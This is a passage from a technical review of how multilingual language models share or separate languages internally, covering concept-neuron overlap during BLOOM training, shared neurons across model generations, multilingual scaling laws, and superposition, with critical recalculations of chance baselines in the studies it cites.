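That conclusion assumes the removal worked. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, removed up to ten such directions at each layer of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In three of the models, the accuracy of a probe trained before the removal fell from 100% to between 24% and 36% at the layer they examined most closely. But a new probe trained after the removal still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time at every layer. So if the output language stays the same after removal in the middle layers, it may be only because the model used the information that was left.

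Higher mathematics scores are also hard to interpret, because a model may improve by switching to a language it handles better. Punglia and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B by weakening language directions in the middle layers and strengthening them near the output.

| Change to the model | Correct answers | Answers in the right language | Correct and in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|
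| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The version with the most correct answers gave fewer answers that were both correct and in the right language. Changing only one direction slightly increased the number that met both criteria, but the researchers chose that setting using the same problems they evaluated it on. Giving the unmodified model worked examples in English instead of the problem's language also raised accuracy, by 1.8 points on average, but far more answers were in the wrong language.

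To show where Llama 3.2 1B uses language identity, researchers would need to remove it from every token at one layer until a newly trained linear probe can no longer detect it, then run the remaining layers on the edited vectors. They could measure the prediction error in each language and how often the model answers correctly in the right language. Removing the same number of random directions instead would show how much damage comes from the editing itself. Repeating this at each layer would show where the model depends on language identity, though a linear probe can miss information stored nonlinearly.

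## How overlap grows during training and from one model generation to the next

Most of the studies so far compare languages in finished models. Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, can show when its languages begin to share units. In BLOOM, overlap between languages rises during training, mostly early on. Newer generations of open models also have a higher ratio of shared to language-specific units than older ones. One explanation is that a model lacks the capacity to store every language separately and has to reuse units. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that languages share more units because the model has learned more about what words mean.

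### Neurons that predict a concept

Riemenschneider and Frank followed BLOOM-560M through six checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 400,000. They repeated the main measurements on BLOOM-7B1 and on a 257-million-parameter model they trained themselves on 16 languages. They could save checkpoints of their own model much more often.

They chose 200 concepts, each of them one sense of an English word, such as "earthquake", "joy" or "kitchen". For each concept they collected 100 to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that contain it and 1,000 that do not, and had a translation model convert them all into the other languages. They then ranked the sentences by each neuron's highest activation and scored the ranking by average precision. If three of ten sentences contain the concept and the neuron ranks them first, second and fifth, the score is

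(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87

A neuron that ranked all three at the top would score 1.

This gives every language a list of scores for each concept, with one score per neuron. To compare the lists for two languages, Riemenschneider and Frank calculated their correlation, the proportion of top-500 neurons they share, and their mutual information, which is how much knowing one list reduces uncertainty about the other.

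All three measures were low at step 1,000, were much higher by step 100,000, and changed little after that. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems because they all use the same scores. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the mutual information would be −½ ln(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so mutual information and correlation would have to rise together.

By the end, two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons, or about 83. Riemenschneider and Frank call this substantial, given that they analysed more than 200 million feed-forward parameters. That figure counts weights, however, and the relevant number is the number of neurons. BLOOM-560M has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, or about 98,000 in total. Two random sets of 500 would share

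500² / 98,304 ≈ 2.5 neurons

or 0.5% of each set. The measured overlap is about 33 times higher. Even if all 500 neurons came from the same six layers, chance would account for only 2%.

A stricter baseline would compare different concepts, such as "earthquake" in Spanish and "kitchen" in French, because some neurons may score well for many concepts. Names and numbers shared by the translations could also raise the overlap at every checkpoint, but they are less likely to explain its increase between checkpoints.

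Shared word pieces cannot explain all of it either. Languages in Latin script resembled one another more than they resembled the rest, but Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which belong to one family and use four different scripts, also had similar scores.

In the untrained model, the first layer had the most concept neurons, presumably because an untrained network can only react to particular tokens. They were even more concentrated there at step 1,000, but by step 100,000 they had spread to later layers. The early layers still had many at that point, but languages shared few of them. Overlap grew mainly in layers 10 to 17.

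### Language probes at two points in training

Overlap between concept neurons rose during training, but the probes that Riemenschneider and Frank trained to identify a token's language became less accurate in the early and middle layers. At step 1,000, the probes did well at every layer and improved slightly with depth. By step 400,000, they matched that accuracy only near the output. Most of the decline came after step 100,000, when overlap had almost stopped rising, so the two changes do not look like a single process.

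Riemenschneider and Frank interpret the decline as a shift from language-specific to more general representations. However, they trained the probes on only 80 tokens per language. Early in training, when a network has learned little besides which tokens belong to which language, so few examples would be enough for a probe to identify the language. Later the same vectors also have to represent topic, grammar and context, so a probe may need more examples. The lower accuracy could therefore mean that the language signal is less prominent, not that it has disappeared. In Llama 3.2 1B, the language can still be identified from sentence averages at every layer.

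### From Spanish neurons to English text

Riemenschneider and Frank tested what the concept neurons do by taking the top 500 for a concept in Spanish and fixing each at its median value on Spanish sentences containing that concept. With these neurons fixed, BLOOM-560M generated 100 short texts for each of the 200 concepts, given only a start marker. A language detector then identified the language of each text.

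| Training step | Language of the text |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Mostly punctuation |
| 10,000 | Mainly Spanish, with a good deal of English and some Portuguese and Chinese |
| 100,000 | Mainly English, then Chinese and Spanish |
| 300,000 | Mainly Chinese, English and French |
| 400,000 | Mainly English, with little Spanish |

At training step 10,000, the Spanish neurons for "earthquake" produced Spanish text about volcanoes and tremors. At step 400,000, they produced an English report of strong earthquakes in Japan. Riemenschneider and Frank conclude that the neurons had come to represent the concept independently of Spanish.

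The examples support this, but the study measured only the language of the texts, not how often they were about the right concept. The study also needs a comparison with text that an unmodified BLOOM-560M writes from the start marker alone. If that text is mostly English by step 400,000, the study's English output shows only that the neurons no longer push the model towards Spanish. The Swahili results suggest a strong default of this kind, because neurons found in Swahili text produced hardly any Swahili at any checkpoint.

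Only about 83 of the 500 Spanish neurons would also be in the English top 500 for the same concept. Perhaps those 83 cause most of the effect on English text, or perhaps many of the others also affect it despite ranking below the English top 500. Activating each group separately would show which.

### Whether a language-specific stage comes first

According to Riemenschneider and Frank, the model first builds separate representations for "house", "casa" and "Haus", and later merges them. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) looked for this sequence in 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, and did not find it.

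They used the averaging method of Dumas and colleagues. For example, they took vectors for "mill" from translation prompts such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, averaged them, and inserted the result while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model answers *moulin* ("mill"), it can use a representation taken from other languages. The test covered 256 pairs of nouns.

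From early checkpoints onwards, the model produced the inserted concept at least about as accurately as it translated that concept normally for most language pairs. The averaged vectors also worked about as well as vectors from a prompt entirely in English. If the early model had kept its concepts separate by language, averaging across languages should have made the vectors much less usable than the English ones. Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific concept spaces "do not strongly precede" shared ones.

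Some of the improvement over normal translation came from choosing a different meaning of an ambiguous word. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and inserting the average changed the answer from "avocado" to "lawyer", the expected translation. The average was not ambiguous because few other languages use one word for both.

The two studies may have looked at different periods of training. BLOOM-560M was trained on about 341 billion tokens over roughly 600,000 steps, so step 10,000 comes after about 6 billion tokens and step 100,000 after about 57 billion. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens. If its 26 checkpoints are evenly spaced, they are about 150 billion tokens apart, and a language-specific stage as short as BLOOM's would have ended before the first checkpoint. EuroLLM's training text also included translations, which may speed up sharing between languages early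 in training.

It is also uncertain which training step the BLOOM checkpoint comes from. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) reports that the public files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 of BLOOM-560M are duplicates, and excludes both. The file behaves like a model early in training, so the label "10,000" is probably correct. But this checkpoint provides the clearest evidence for a Spanish-specific stage, and a second model with checkpoints from the same period would make the case much stronger.

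Language-specific units can remain even when languages share representations. Leino and Tiedemann trained four English–Finnish models, one without translated sentences and three with them. At the end of training, the model trained without them had 496 neurons that detected Finnish with an average precision of at least 0.9, and the other three had between 398 and 437. Yet the two languages' representations were about equally similar in all four models, so the number of language-specific neurons is a poor measure of how much two languages share representations.

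### Whether limited capacity forces languages to share

Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the rise to compression. At first, the model has room to memorise each language separately. As it learns more, it runs short of capacity, and storing a concept once for all languages takes less space than storing it separately for each. This explanation draws on information bottleneck theory, in which a network first fits its data and then discards details it does not need. Models have limited room for languages, and *ATLAS* (2025) measures the penalty for adding more.

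Overlap could rise during training even in a model with capacity to spare, so a rise does not show that a shortage of capacity is the cause. Early in training, the model has learned little about meaning, so a neuron can predict "earthquake" only by reacting to particular tokens, which differ between languages. Later, it can recognise the concept from its context, such as damage, magnitude or aftershocks, and these contexts are similar in every language. Reusing a unit also lets the model apply what it has learned in one language to another that has little training text.

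The measurements also do not show that the model uses fewer neurons. The method always counts exactly 500 per language, so it cannot detect whether a concept needs more or fewer over time. Two languages that share 83 neurons use 917 different ones between them, only 8% fewer than the 1,000 they would use if they shared none.

An earlier result has the same two explanations. *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (2020) trained BERT on only 200,000 sentences per language. The model matched words with their translations less well than GloVe and Word2Vec, much simpler methods that learn one vector per word. The compression hypothesis predicts this, because a large model can fit a small amount of text without sharing units across languages. But the model could also have done poorly because it had little text from which to learn what the words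 mean.

A better test is to train models of different sizes on the same text. Smaller models should share more units across languages if a shortage of capacity drives sharing, while larger models should share at least as many if better learning of meaning drives it. Because smaller models learn each language less well, researchers would have to compare models at similar levels of performance. They would also have to select the same fraction of units from each model so that chance overlap is equal.

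BLOOM-560M and BLOOM-7B1 were trained on the same corpus, so they are suitable for part of this test. Riemenschneider and Frank report that overlap rises in both and peaks in the middle layers, but they do not compare how high it gets. Their figures would need adjusting before that comparison, because they used 100 concepts for the larger model instead of 200. The larger model also has about five times as many neurons, so the expected overlap between two random sets of 500 neurons is 0.1% instead of 0.5%. Their own small model cannot be used in the comparison because it was trained on different text and languages.

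Wang and colleagues come closest to running the test, with three BLOOM models trained on the same text. They measured overlap between languages in elements of the residual-stream vector instead of feed-forward neurons. For each grammatical property, such as number or gender, they found the 50 elements that best predict it in each language, then averaged the overlap over all language pairs.

| Model | Elements in the vector | Overlap by chance | Overlap during training |
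|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 4.9% | Highest of the three for most of training, then almost none at step 600,000 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 1,536 | 3.3% | Almost none at step 400,000, then a recovery |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 2,048 | 2.4% | Steady rise |

The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training, as the compression hypothesis predicts. But 50 elements are a larger share of a shorter vector, so chance overlap is also about twice as high in the smallest model as in the largest. This matters where measured overlap is low, as it is for grammatical case, which averaged 7% in the finished BLOOM-560M, not far above the 4.9% expected by chance. Repeating the comparison with 5% of the elements in each model would remove the difference in chance overlap.

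The sudden drops probably don't reflect a change in sharing between languages, because the models also became much worse in English at those checkpoints. Wang and colleagues mention errors in saving the files as a possible cause. Riemenschneider and Frank excluded two checkpoints of BLOOM-560M as apparently corrupted, and their series ends at step 400,000, so the checkpoint with almost no overlap is probably one of the two they excluded.

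These checkpoints also affect the link that Wang and colleagues report between overlap and the transfer of skills from English to other languages. Across checkpoints of BLOOM-560M, average overlap correlated with transfer at 0.81 for judging sentence pairs and 0.94 for labelling parts of speech. A broken checkpoint would score badly on everything, which could produce much of that correlation. In BLOOM-1.7B, which had no such drop, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.26, too weak to be significant with only four checkpoints. When Wang and colleagues treated each language pair separately, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.53, which is better evidence of a link.

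If capacity pressure were the main reason for sharing, a large enough model might align its languages less well than a smaller one. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* raised this possibility in 2022 and left it open, noting that larger models trained on more data had so far produced much better cross-lingual representations. Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed more overlap than Anthropic's smaller research model, although their training data may differ. Both results suggest that capacity pressure is not the only cause of sharing, though neither rules it out as one cause.

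### Shared neurons in newer open models

A comparison of model generations has a similar problem. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searched 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, for neurons that matter in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German.

They used the same broad definition of a neuron as Zhao and colleagues, and the same test of whether removing it matters on every text in a language. In practice, they estimated the effect from the change in the neuron's own layer, using 1,000 sentences per language. If N_ℓ is the set for language ℓ, then

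shared = neurons in all six sets
exclusive to ℓ = N_ℓ without the shared neurons
ratio = number shared / average number exclusive

The shared and exclusive groups each contain roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. Six random sets of that size would almost never have a neuron common to all six, so the shared group is far larger than chance would produce.

The ratio rose from one generation to the next, such as from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Among models of similar size in the same series, its correlation with scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics averaged 0.92. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of these groups contain only three models, and three unrelated pairs of numbers would reach a correlation of 0.92 or more about one time in eight. The average over several groups is stronger evidence, but any two quantities that tend to rise with each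 release will correlate. Newer generations have usually trained on more text, which would increase both the pressure on capacity and the model's knowledge of meaning.

"Exclusive" is a misleading name for the second group, because a neuron that matters in five of the six languages counts as exclusive in each of those five. The ratio therefore depends on how many languages the researchers compare, and on which ones. If English and French each have 1,000 neurons, with 600 in common, then adding Swahili, whose 1,000 neurons include 300 of those 600, reduces the shared group from 600 to 300.

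| Languages compared | Shared | Exclusive to each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 600 | 400 | 1.50 |
| English, French and Swahili | 300 | 700 | 0.43 |

Now 300 neurons used for both English and French count as exclusive to English and also as exclusive to French, even though nothing about either language has changed.

Chen and colleagues used the same six languages for every model, so the number of languages cannot explain the rise, but improvement in one weak language could. If older models handled Swahili badly and newer ones handle it well, the Swahili set may have come to resemble the others. That would enlarge the shared group even if the other five languages shared no more than before. Leaving out each language in turn, or reporting overlap for every pair, would test this.

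Chen and colleagues also measured how much the shared neurons matter. They switched off each group and recorded the increase in perplexity, then calculated

importance = (increase without shared neurons / number shared) / (increase without exclusive neurons / number exclusive)

A value of 1 means that removing a shared neuron does as much damage, on average, as removing an exclusive one. In Llama 1 and the Qwen1.5 models, the two groups had comparable effects. In Qwen2.5, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones, while removing the same number of random neurons hardly changed perplexity. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons of recent models have become language-agnostic and may support abstract thought.

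Perplexity exaggerates such differences because it is the exponential of the loss. If removing one group raises the loss from 2 to 4, perplexity rises by about 47. If removing the other raises it from 2 to 12, perplexity rises by about 163,000. The second increase is five times the first when measured in loss, but about 3,400 times the first when measured in perplexity. Comparing the losses directly would be fairer.

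Neurons that matter on every text in six languages probably include some that the network needs for any input. Removing those would break the model even if they had nothing to do with meaning. Measuring the damage on code or lists of numbers would help distinguish general breakdown from the loss of something that languages share.

Chen and colleagues trained only one group of neurons at a time on general text, then tested the model on mathematics in five languages. In Llama 3.2 3B, training the shared neurons raised the average score by 5.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the exclusive neurons and 0.7 for random ones. In the 1B version, the exclusive neurons did better, with a gain of 4.2 points against 3.1. On average, training either group helped more than training random neurons. But the differences between the two groups are small for a test in which training random neurons raised the 3B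 model's German score by 6 points and slightly lowered the other four.

### Social-bias neurons and the missing chance level

Without a chance level for comparison, researchers can describe similar overlaps in opposite ways. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) took the set size of 500 and the overlap formula from Riemenschneider and Frank. They found overlaps between languages of 6.6% to 30.6% and call the neurons "largely distinct". Riemenschneider and Frank call an overlap of one sixth (about 17%) substantial, though it is near the middle of that range.

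Gamboa and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They gave each model sentences with a blank that either a stereotyped or a less stereotyped word could fill, such as "women" or "men" before "are always too sensitive". For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and estimated how much this widened the gap between the probabilities of the two words. They defined each language's bias neurons as the 500 with the largest effect.

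They do not report a chance level, but their neuron counts are enough to calculate one.

| Model | Neurons | Overlap by chance | English–Chinese overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 458,000 | 0.11% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 348,000 | 0.14% | 20.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 352,000 | 0.14% | 16.8% |

If each language's 500 bias neurons were chosen at random, two languages would share fewer than one on average. Even the lowest overlap, 6.6% for Chinese and Filipino in Olmo, means 33 shared neurons, or about 46 times the chance level. Bias neurons are concentrated in the last layers, which makes chance overlap more likely, but not by enough to explain the result. Even if all 500 neurons for each language were in Olmo's last two layers, the chance level would be only about 2.3%. The languages have mostly different bias neurons, as Gamboa and colleagues write, but they share many more than they would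 by chance.

The method is probably biased toward finding differences between languages, because it selects neurons by their effect on the next word, and the late layers have to produce that word in a particular language. Riemenschneider and Frank selected neurons by how they respond to a sentence, and found most of the overlap in the middle layers. Comparing bias neurons layer by layer would show whether the languages share more of them before the late layers.

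Pairs that include Filipino consistently had low overlap, which Gamboa and colleagues attribute to Filipino's smaller share of the training text. But the Filipino sentences cover only gender and sexual orientation, while those in the other three languages also cover religion, age, nationality, disability and social class. This difference in subject could also produce low overlap. Restricting all four languages to sentences about gender and sexual orientation would remove the difference and would require no new data.

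## What each added language costs a model of limited size

Researchers measure how much worse a model gets at French when it also has to learn Thai by training models on different numbers of languages and comparing their loss on each one. Overlap counts can't measure this, though they can show that two languages use many of the same units. Adding languages often makes a model somewhat worse at the ones it already had, but much less than it would if every language needed its own parameters.

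In a model of fixed size, the first extra languages can help, mainly because languages with little text benefit from what the model learns in others. As the number grows, performance usually falls on languages with plenty of text, and eventually on all languages. Conneau and colleagues named this effect the curse of multilinguality in 2020, in the paper that introduced XLM-R.

### A loss formula that counts languages

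A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. *ATLAS*, released in October 2025, adds the number of languages. For this part of the study, the researchers trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, drawing equally on each language, and fitted

L = L∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β

Here L is the loss on one language, K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A and B are constants. The second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text.

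The fitted exponents were φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Adding languages therefore increases the loss due to the model's limited size (φ is positive) but reduces the loss due to limited text (ψ is negative), since the model learns something useful from the other languages.

Going from 4 to 16 languages, with the same model size and the same text per language, multiplies the two terms by

4^0.11 ≈ 1.16 (size)
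4^−0.04 ≈ 0.95 (text)

The extra languages lower the loss if the text term starts out more than about three times as large as the size term, and raise it otherwise. This fits the older observation that languages with little text gain the most from being trained together with others.

To cancel the 16% increase in the size term, N^α has to grow by 16%. The study puts the necessary increase in model size at 1.4 times, which implies that α is about 0.45:

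1.16^(1/0.45) ≈ 1.4

The larger model also needs 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less per language than before. Training it takes about 3.8 times as much computation.

The exponents also give a rough measure of how much capacity languages share. If each language needed its own parameters, a model would have N/K of them per language, and the size term would be

A / (N/K)^α = A K^α / N^α

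φ would equal α if each language needed its own separate capacity, and 0 if extra languages took up none. The ratio of φ to α is about 0.24, which is much closer to full sharing than to full separation. If a model for four languages needs N parameters, four such models covering 16 languages would need 4N in total, while a single model for all 16 needs 1.4N.

This ratio is only approximate. When the researchers fitted a similar law to one language at a time, the size exponent ranged from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French. The model would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 with the Swahili exponent or 1.3 with the French one, instead of 1.4. The formula with K also ignores repetition. The 50-language mixture includes languages with little text, such as Samoan and Guarani, and training on repeated text helps a model less than training on new text. Some of the apparent harm from adding languages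 may come from this repetition.

The study also measured how pairs of languages affect each other. The researchers trained models with 2 billion parameters on equal amounts of two languages and counted how many tokens these models needed to match a model trained on only one of them. They measured some pairs directly and estimated the rest from fine-tuning experiments. The resulting score is 0 if the second language makes no difference and negative if it slows learning. It averaged −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so most pairs interfered with each other to some degree. Larger models had less interference.

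How much one language helped another was only weakly correlated with how much the second helped the first (−0.11 across all pairs). Only pairs with the same script and family tended to help each other about equally. Intersection over union is symmetric, so it cannot predict which language in a pair will benefit from the other.

### More stored parameters, same computation per token

A larger ordinary model both stores more and computes more for every token, so the *ATLAS* formula cannot show which of these the extra languages need. Mixture-of-experts models can separate the two. In October 2026, Dag and colleagues fitted a law for them that builds on the *ATLAS* formula. Its basic form is

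L = L∞ + A E^δ K^φ / N^α + B E^ω K^ψ / D^β

Here N includes only active parameters, those that process a given token, and E is the number of experts per layer. Each token uses one expert, so raising E adds stored parameters but hardly any computation. The full version lets α depend on the number of experts and languages, and it gives less weight to repeated text. On configurations not used for fitting, its error was 28% lower than that of the best adapted earlier law.

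The researchers trained 64 models on 1 to 200 languages, with 93 to 590 million active parameters and 1 to 32 experts per layer. The table shows how much the loss on the same 12 languages rose when models trained on 200 languages instead of 12. The comparison holds active parameters and the amount of text in each of the 12 languages constant.

| Experts per layer | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 |
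| 4 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.014 |

The penalty from adding languages is 83% smaller with 32 experts than with one. In three training runs at one model size, the reduction was 84%, 83% and 66%. Adding experts barely changes the computation per token, so the penalty seems to come mainly from languages sharing limited storage. Models with more experts also use a somewhat different training recipe, which may account for part of the reduction.

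The penalty also depends on how long training lasts. In the largest models, 200 languages gave a lower loss than 12 at first but a higher loss later. The two terms of the formula can explain this switch. Early on, the model has seen little text in each language and benefits from text in the others. Later, its size becomes the main limit. Using 32 experts instead of one delayed the switch until the model had used about 2.7 times as much computation.

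A small average penalty can hide losses in particular languages. In one comparison, Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 to 200 languages and used 1.92 times as much computation, which was enough to restore the average loss on the original 50, but 32 of them were still worse off than before. With 2.32 times the original computation, every one of them did at least as well as before.

On two tests of commonsense reasoning, adding experts improved accuracy less with 200 languages than with 12, so lower loss did not always mean a smaller penalty for the added languages.

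### How much room representations need in theory

The measured penalties might suggest that a model runs out of places to put its languages. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, proved in August that the vectors themselves need very little extra room. They asked how many dimensions a space needs to represent the same concepts in L languages under three conditions:

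1. Within each language, concepts have the same order of similarity as in a reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" there, *Hund* must be closer to *Katze* than to *Bellen* in German.
2. A word is closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept, in any language.
3. No two vectors are closer than a fixed limit, so a translation cannot sit at exactly the same point as the original.

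The minimum number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of L. The proof builds a suitable space by attaching a language vector u to each concept vector z. If both have length 1, the combined vector is

x = (z, u) / √2

and the cosine similarity of two such vectors is the average of their concept similarity and their language similarity. Suppose that different concepts have a similarity of at most 0.6 and that different languages have a similarity between 0.7 and 0.9.

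| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same concept, different languages | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Different concepts, same language | 0.80 at most |
| Different concepts, different languages | 0.75 at most |

Translations are always closest, so the second condition is met. Within a language, the language part adds the same amount to every similarity, so the concepts stay in the same order.

The construction also needs enough language vectors whose similarities fall in the permitted range. The number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so each doubling of the number of languages requires only about the same few extra dimensions. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly the number spoken in the world. By comparison, even BLOOM-560M has vectors with 1,024 dimensions. The construction resembles what Chang and colleagues found in XLM-R,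 where the representations of different languages vary in similar ways around different centres.

The theorem assumes that every language has the same concepts, related in the same way. Bafna and colleagues note that concepts found in only some languages would need additional dimensions. More importantly for capacity, the theorem concerns the number of dimensions in the vectors, not the number of parameters needed to produce them. A model still has to learn that *Hund* belongs near "dog", and where every other word in every language belongs. The number of such facts grows roughly in proportion to the number of languages, even if the number of dimensions hardly grows.

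Trained models often fall short of what the theorem allows. Bafna and colleagues trained small four-layer encoders on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. The set-ups differed in whether the total text grew with the number of languages, how it was divided between languages, and which languages were tested. The researchers checked whether sentences had the same neighbours as in a strong English model, and whether translations were close together. In four set-ups, both measures got worse as languages were added. In the other four, at least one stayed stable or improved, generally because the tested languages kept most of their training text.

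They conclude that the curse of multilinguality comes from data and training conditions. Their experiments support a large role for data, but they cannot rule out a role for model size because all the encoders were the same size. Dag and colleagues found a penalty in models with one expert per layer even when each language kept the same amount of text. The penalty shrank when they added parameters, which points to a limit on how much the model can store, but not to a limit on the dimensions of its vectors.

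### Two measured penalties and their possible causes

Two other studies from 2026 found that multilingual models did worse on specific tasks and tried to explain why. Both mention limited capacity, but their results also fit other explanations.

Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, tested whether models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. People had rated how related a word's meanings were in pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". The researchers measured the distance between a model's two vectors for the shared word and calculated how well these distances predicted the ratings. They compared 20 models trained on only English or only Spanish with four multilingual ones, all from older families such as BERT. With model size and layer accounted for, the multilingual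 models' distances explained 0.16 less of the variation in the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The multilingual models also differed in three ways that might explain the penalty. Their vectors pointed in more similar directions, which makes meanings harder to separate. In Spanish, their attention heads gave less weight to the word that settles the meaning. Their tokenizers also split words into more pieces. Together, these differences statistically accounted for the penalty, so knowing whether a model was multilingual did not help explain it any further.

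The attention result is hard to interpret because, in the combined analysis, more attention to the deciding word went with worse performance. Word splitting predicted performance much better than the direction of the vectors, which on its own barely improved the predictions. If splitting is the cause, the shortage is in the vocabulary, and a better tokenizer might help more than extra neurons. However, Trott and Rivière stress that their evidence is correlational and that one factor may cause the others.

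The second study, Rahbar's *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), varied the number of languages. It trained models to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. Each model had 1.49 million parameters and learned one to twelve languages or language mixtures from scratch. The score is the share of necessary corrections a model makes, minus a penalty for changing words that were already correct. On ten of the twelve datasets, the average score was 0.312 for models trained on one language, peaked at 0.316 with two, and fell to 0.191 with twelve, 40% below the peak.

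Rahbar repeated the experiment with the total amount of training text held constant, and the score fell by 52%. Rahbar takes this as evidence that the languages compete for capacity in a model of fixed size. But when the total is constant, each added language leaves less text for the others, which could explain the steeper fall.

Even in the main experiment, where each language kept all its text, the models were trained less on each one as more were added. Training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 words, or about 2 million words, which allows up to 58 passes through the English data alone but only about 7 through all twelve datasets together. English, which fell from 0.384 to 0.088, may have had too little training. Rahbar acknowledges that the study does not separate the amount of training from the other possible causes.

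More capacity would not resolve words that are ambiguous between languages, because the model reads one word at a time and its character set includes no symbol for the language. For example, "u" usually means "you" in informal English, but it is also the correct spelling of the Croatian word for "in". Adding a language marker and training models of several sizes until they stop improving would show how much of the penalty comes from limited capacity.

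Spanish and Italian, the two exceptions, had negative scores throughout and improved when other languages were added. Their training data also had the fewest words to correct, about 550 and 920. This fits the *ATLAS* formula, in which extra languages can help when the amount of text is the main limit.

### More features than neurons

None of these measurements requires looking inside the model. Counting shared units would be an easier way to estimate capacity if each unit held a fixed amount of information, but a neuron may help represent more than one feature. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents features as directions across many neurons, and it can represent more features than it has neurons if the features interfere slightly with one another.

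A network with two neurons, for example, could represent five features as directions 72° apart. If one feature is active with a strength of 1, the reading is 1 in that feature's direction, 0.31 in the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 in the other two. The network can recover the right feature by ignoring readings of 0.31 or less. But if two features 144° apart are active together, the reading is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the inactive feature between them, so the network detects the wrong feature. If features are rarely active, this rarely happens, and the network can represent all five with only occasional errors.

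Neuron overlap between languages can be misleading. Suppose that, across two neurons, a feature found only in English text has the direction (0.9, 0.4) and a feature found only in Spanish text has the direction (0.4, 0.9). Both neurons are active in both languages, so the overlap is 1, but the languages share no features. Adding a third language with its own direction could make errors more frequent and raise the loss without changing the number of active neurons.

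A neuron that responds to several features does not prove that a model is using superposition or has run out of room. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on LessWrong, describes three other causes. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons. For example, two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) fit into two neurons without interfering, yet each neuron responds to both.

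### The case for neurons as units

Several results from 2026 suggest that neurons are better units of analysis than researchers had assumed when they turned to learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse-autoencoder features do.

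In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper.

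*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. A neuron that is active in both English and Spanish therefore changes the residual stream along the same line in both languages. This makes a shared neuron more informative than it would be if that line could change with the language.

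A neuron that counts as active in two languages can still have opposite effects in them. In Llama models, a second value, which can be negative, multiplies the activation that Tang and colleagues counted. The neuron could therefore add its vector in one language and subtract it in the other. Recording the sign of the product would reveal such cases.

The 1% figure measures how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same moment, not how many roles the neuron has across different texts. A neuron could promote one concept in English and an unrelated one in Spanish without ever adding both at once.

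*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron can have two jobs even if each pole has only one. Cammarata argues that when a network has limited capacity, its neurons represent broader concepts, such as all cars rather than particular kinds, instead of combining unrelated ones.

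If this also holds for languages, a small model might use one neuron for a concept in every language, while a larger one might have room for finer distinctions. The essay presents its view as a working hypothesis, which for language models is based on preliminary audits. It also says that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing, including whether similar idioms in two languages count as one. Research on shared units is trying to answer that same question.

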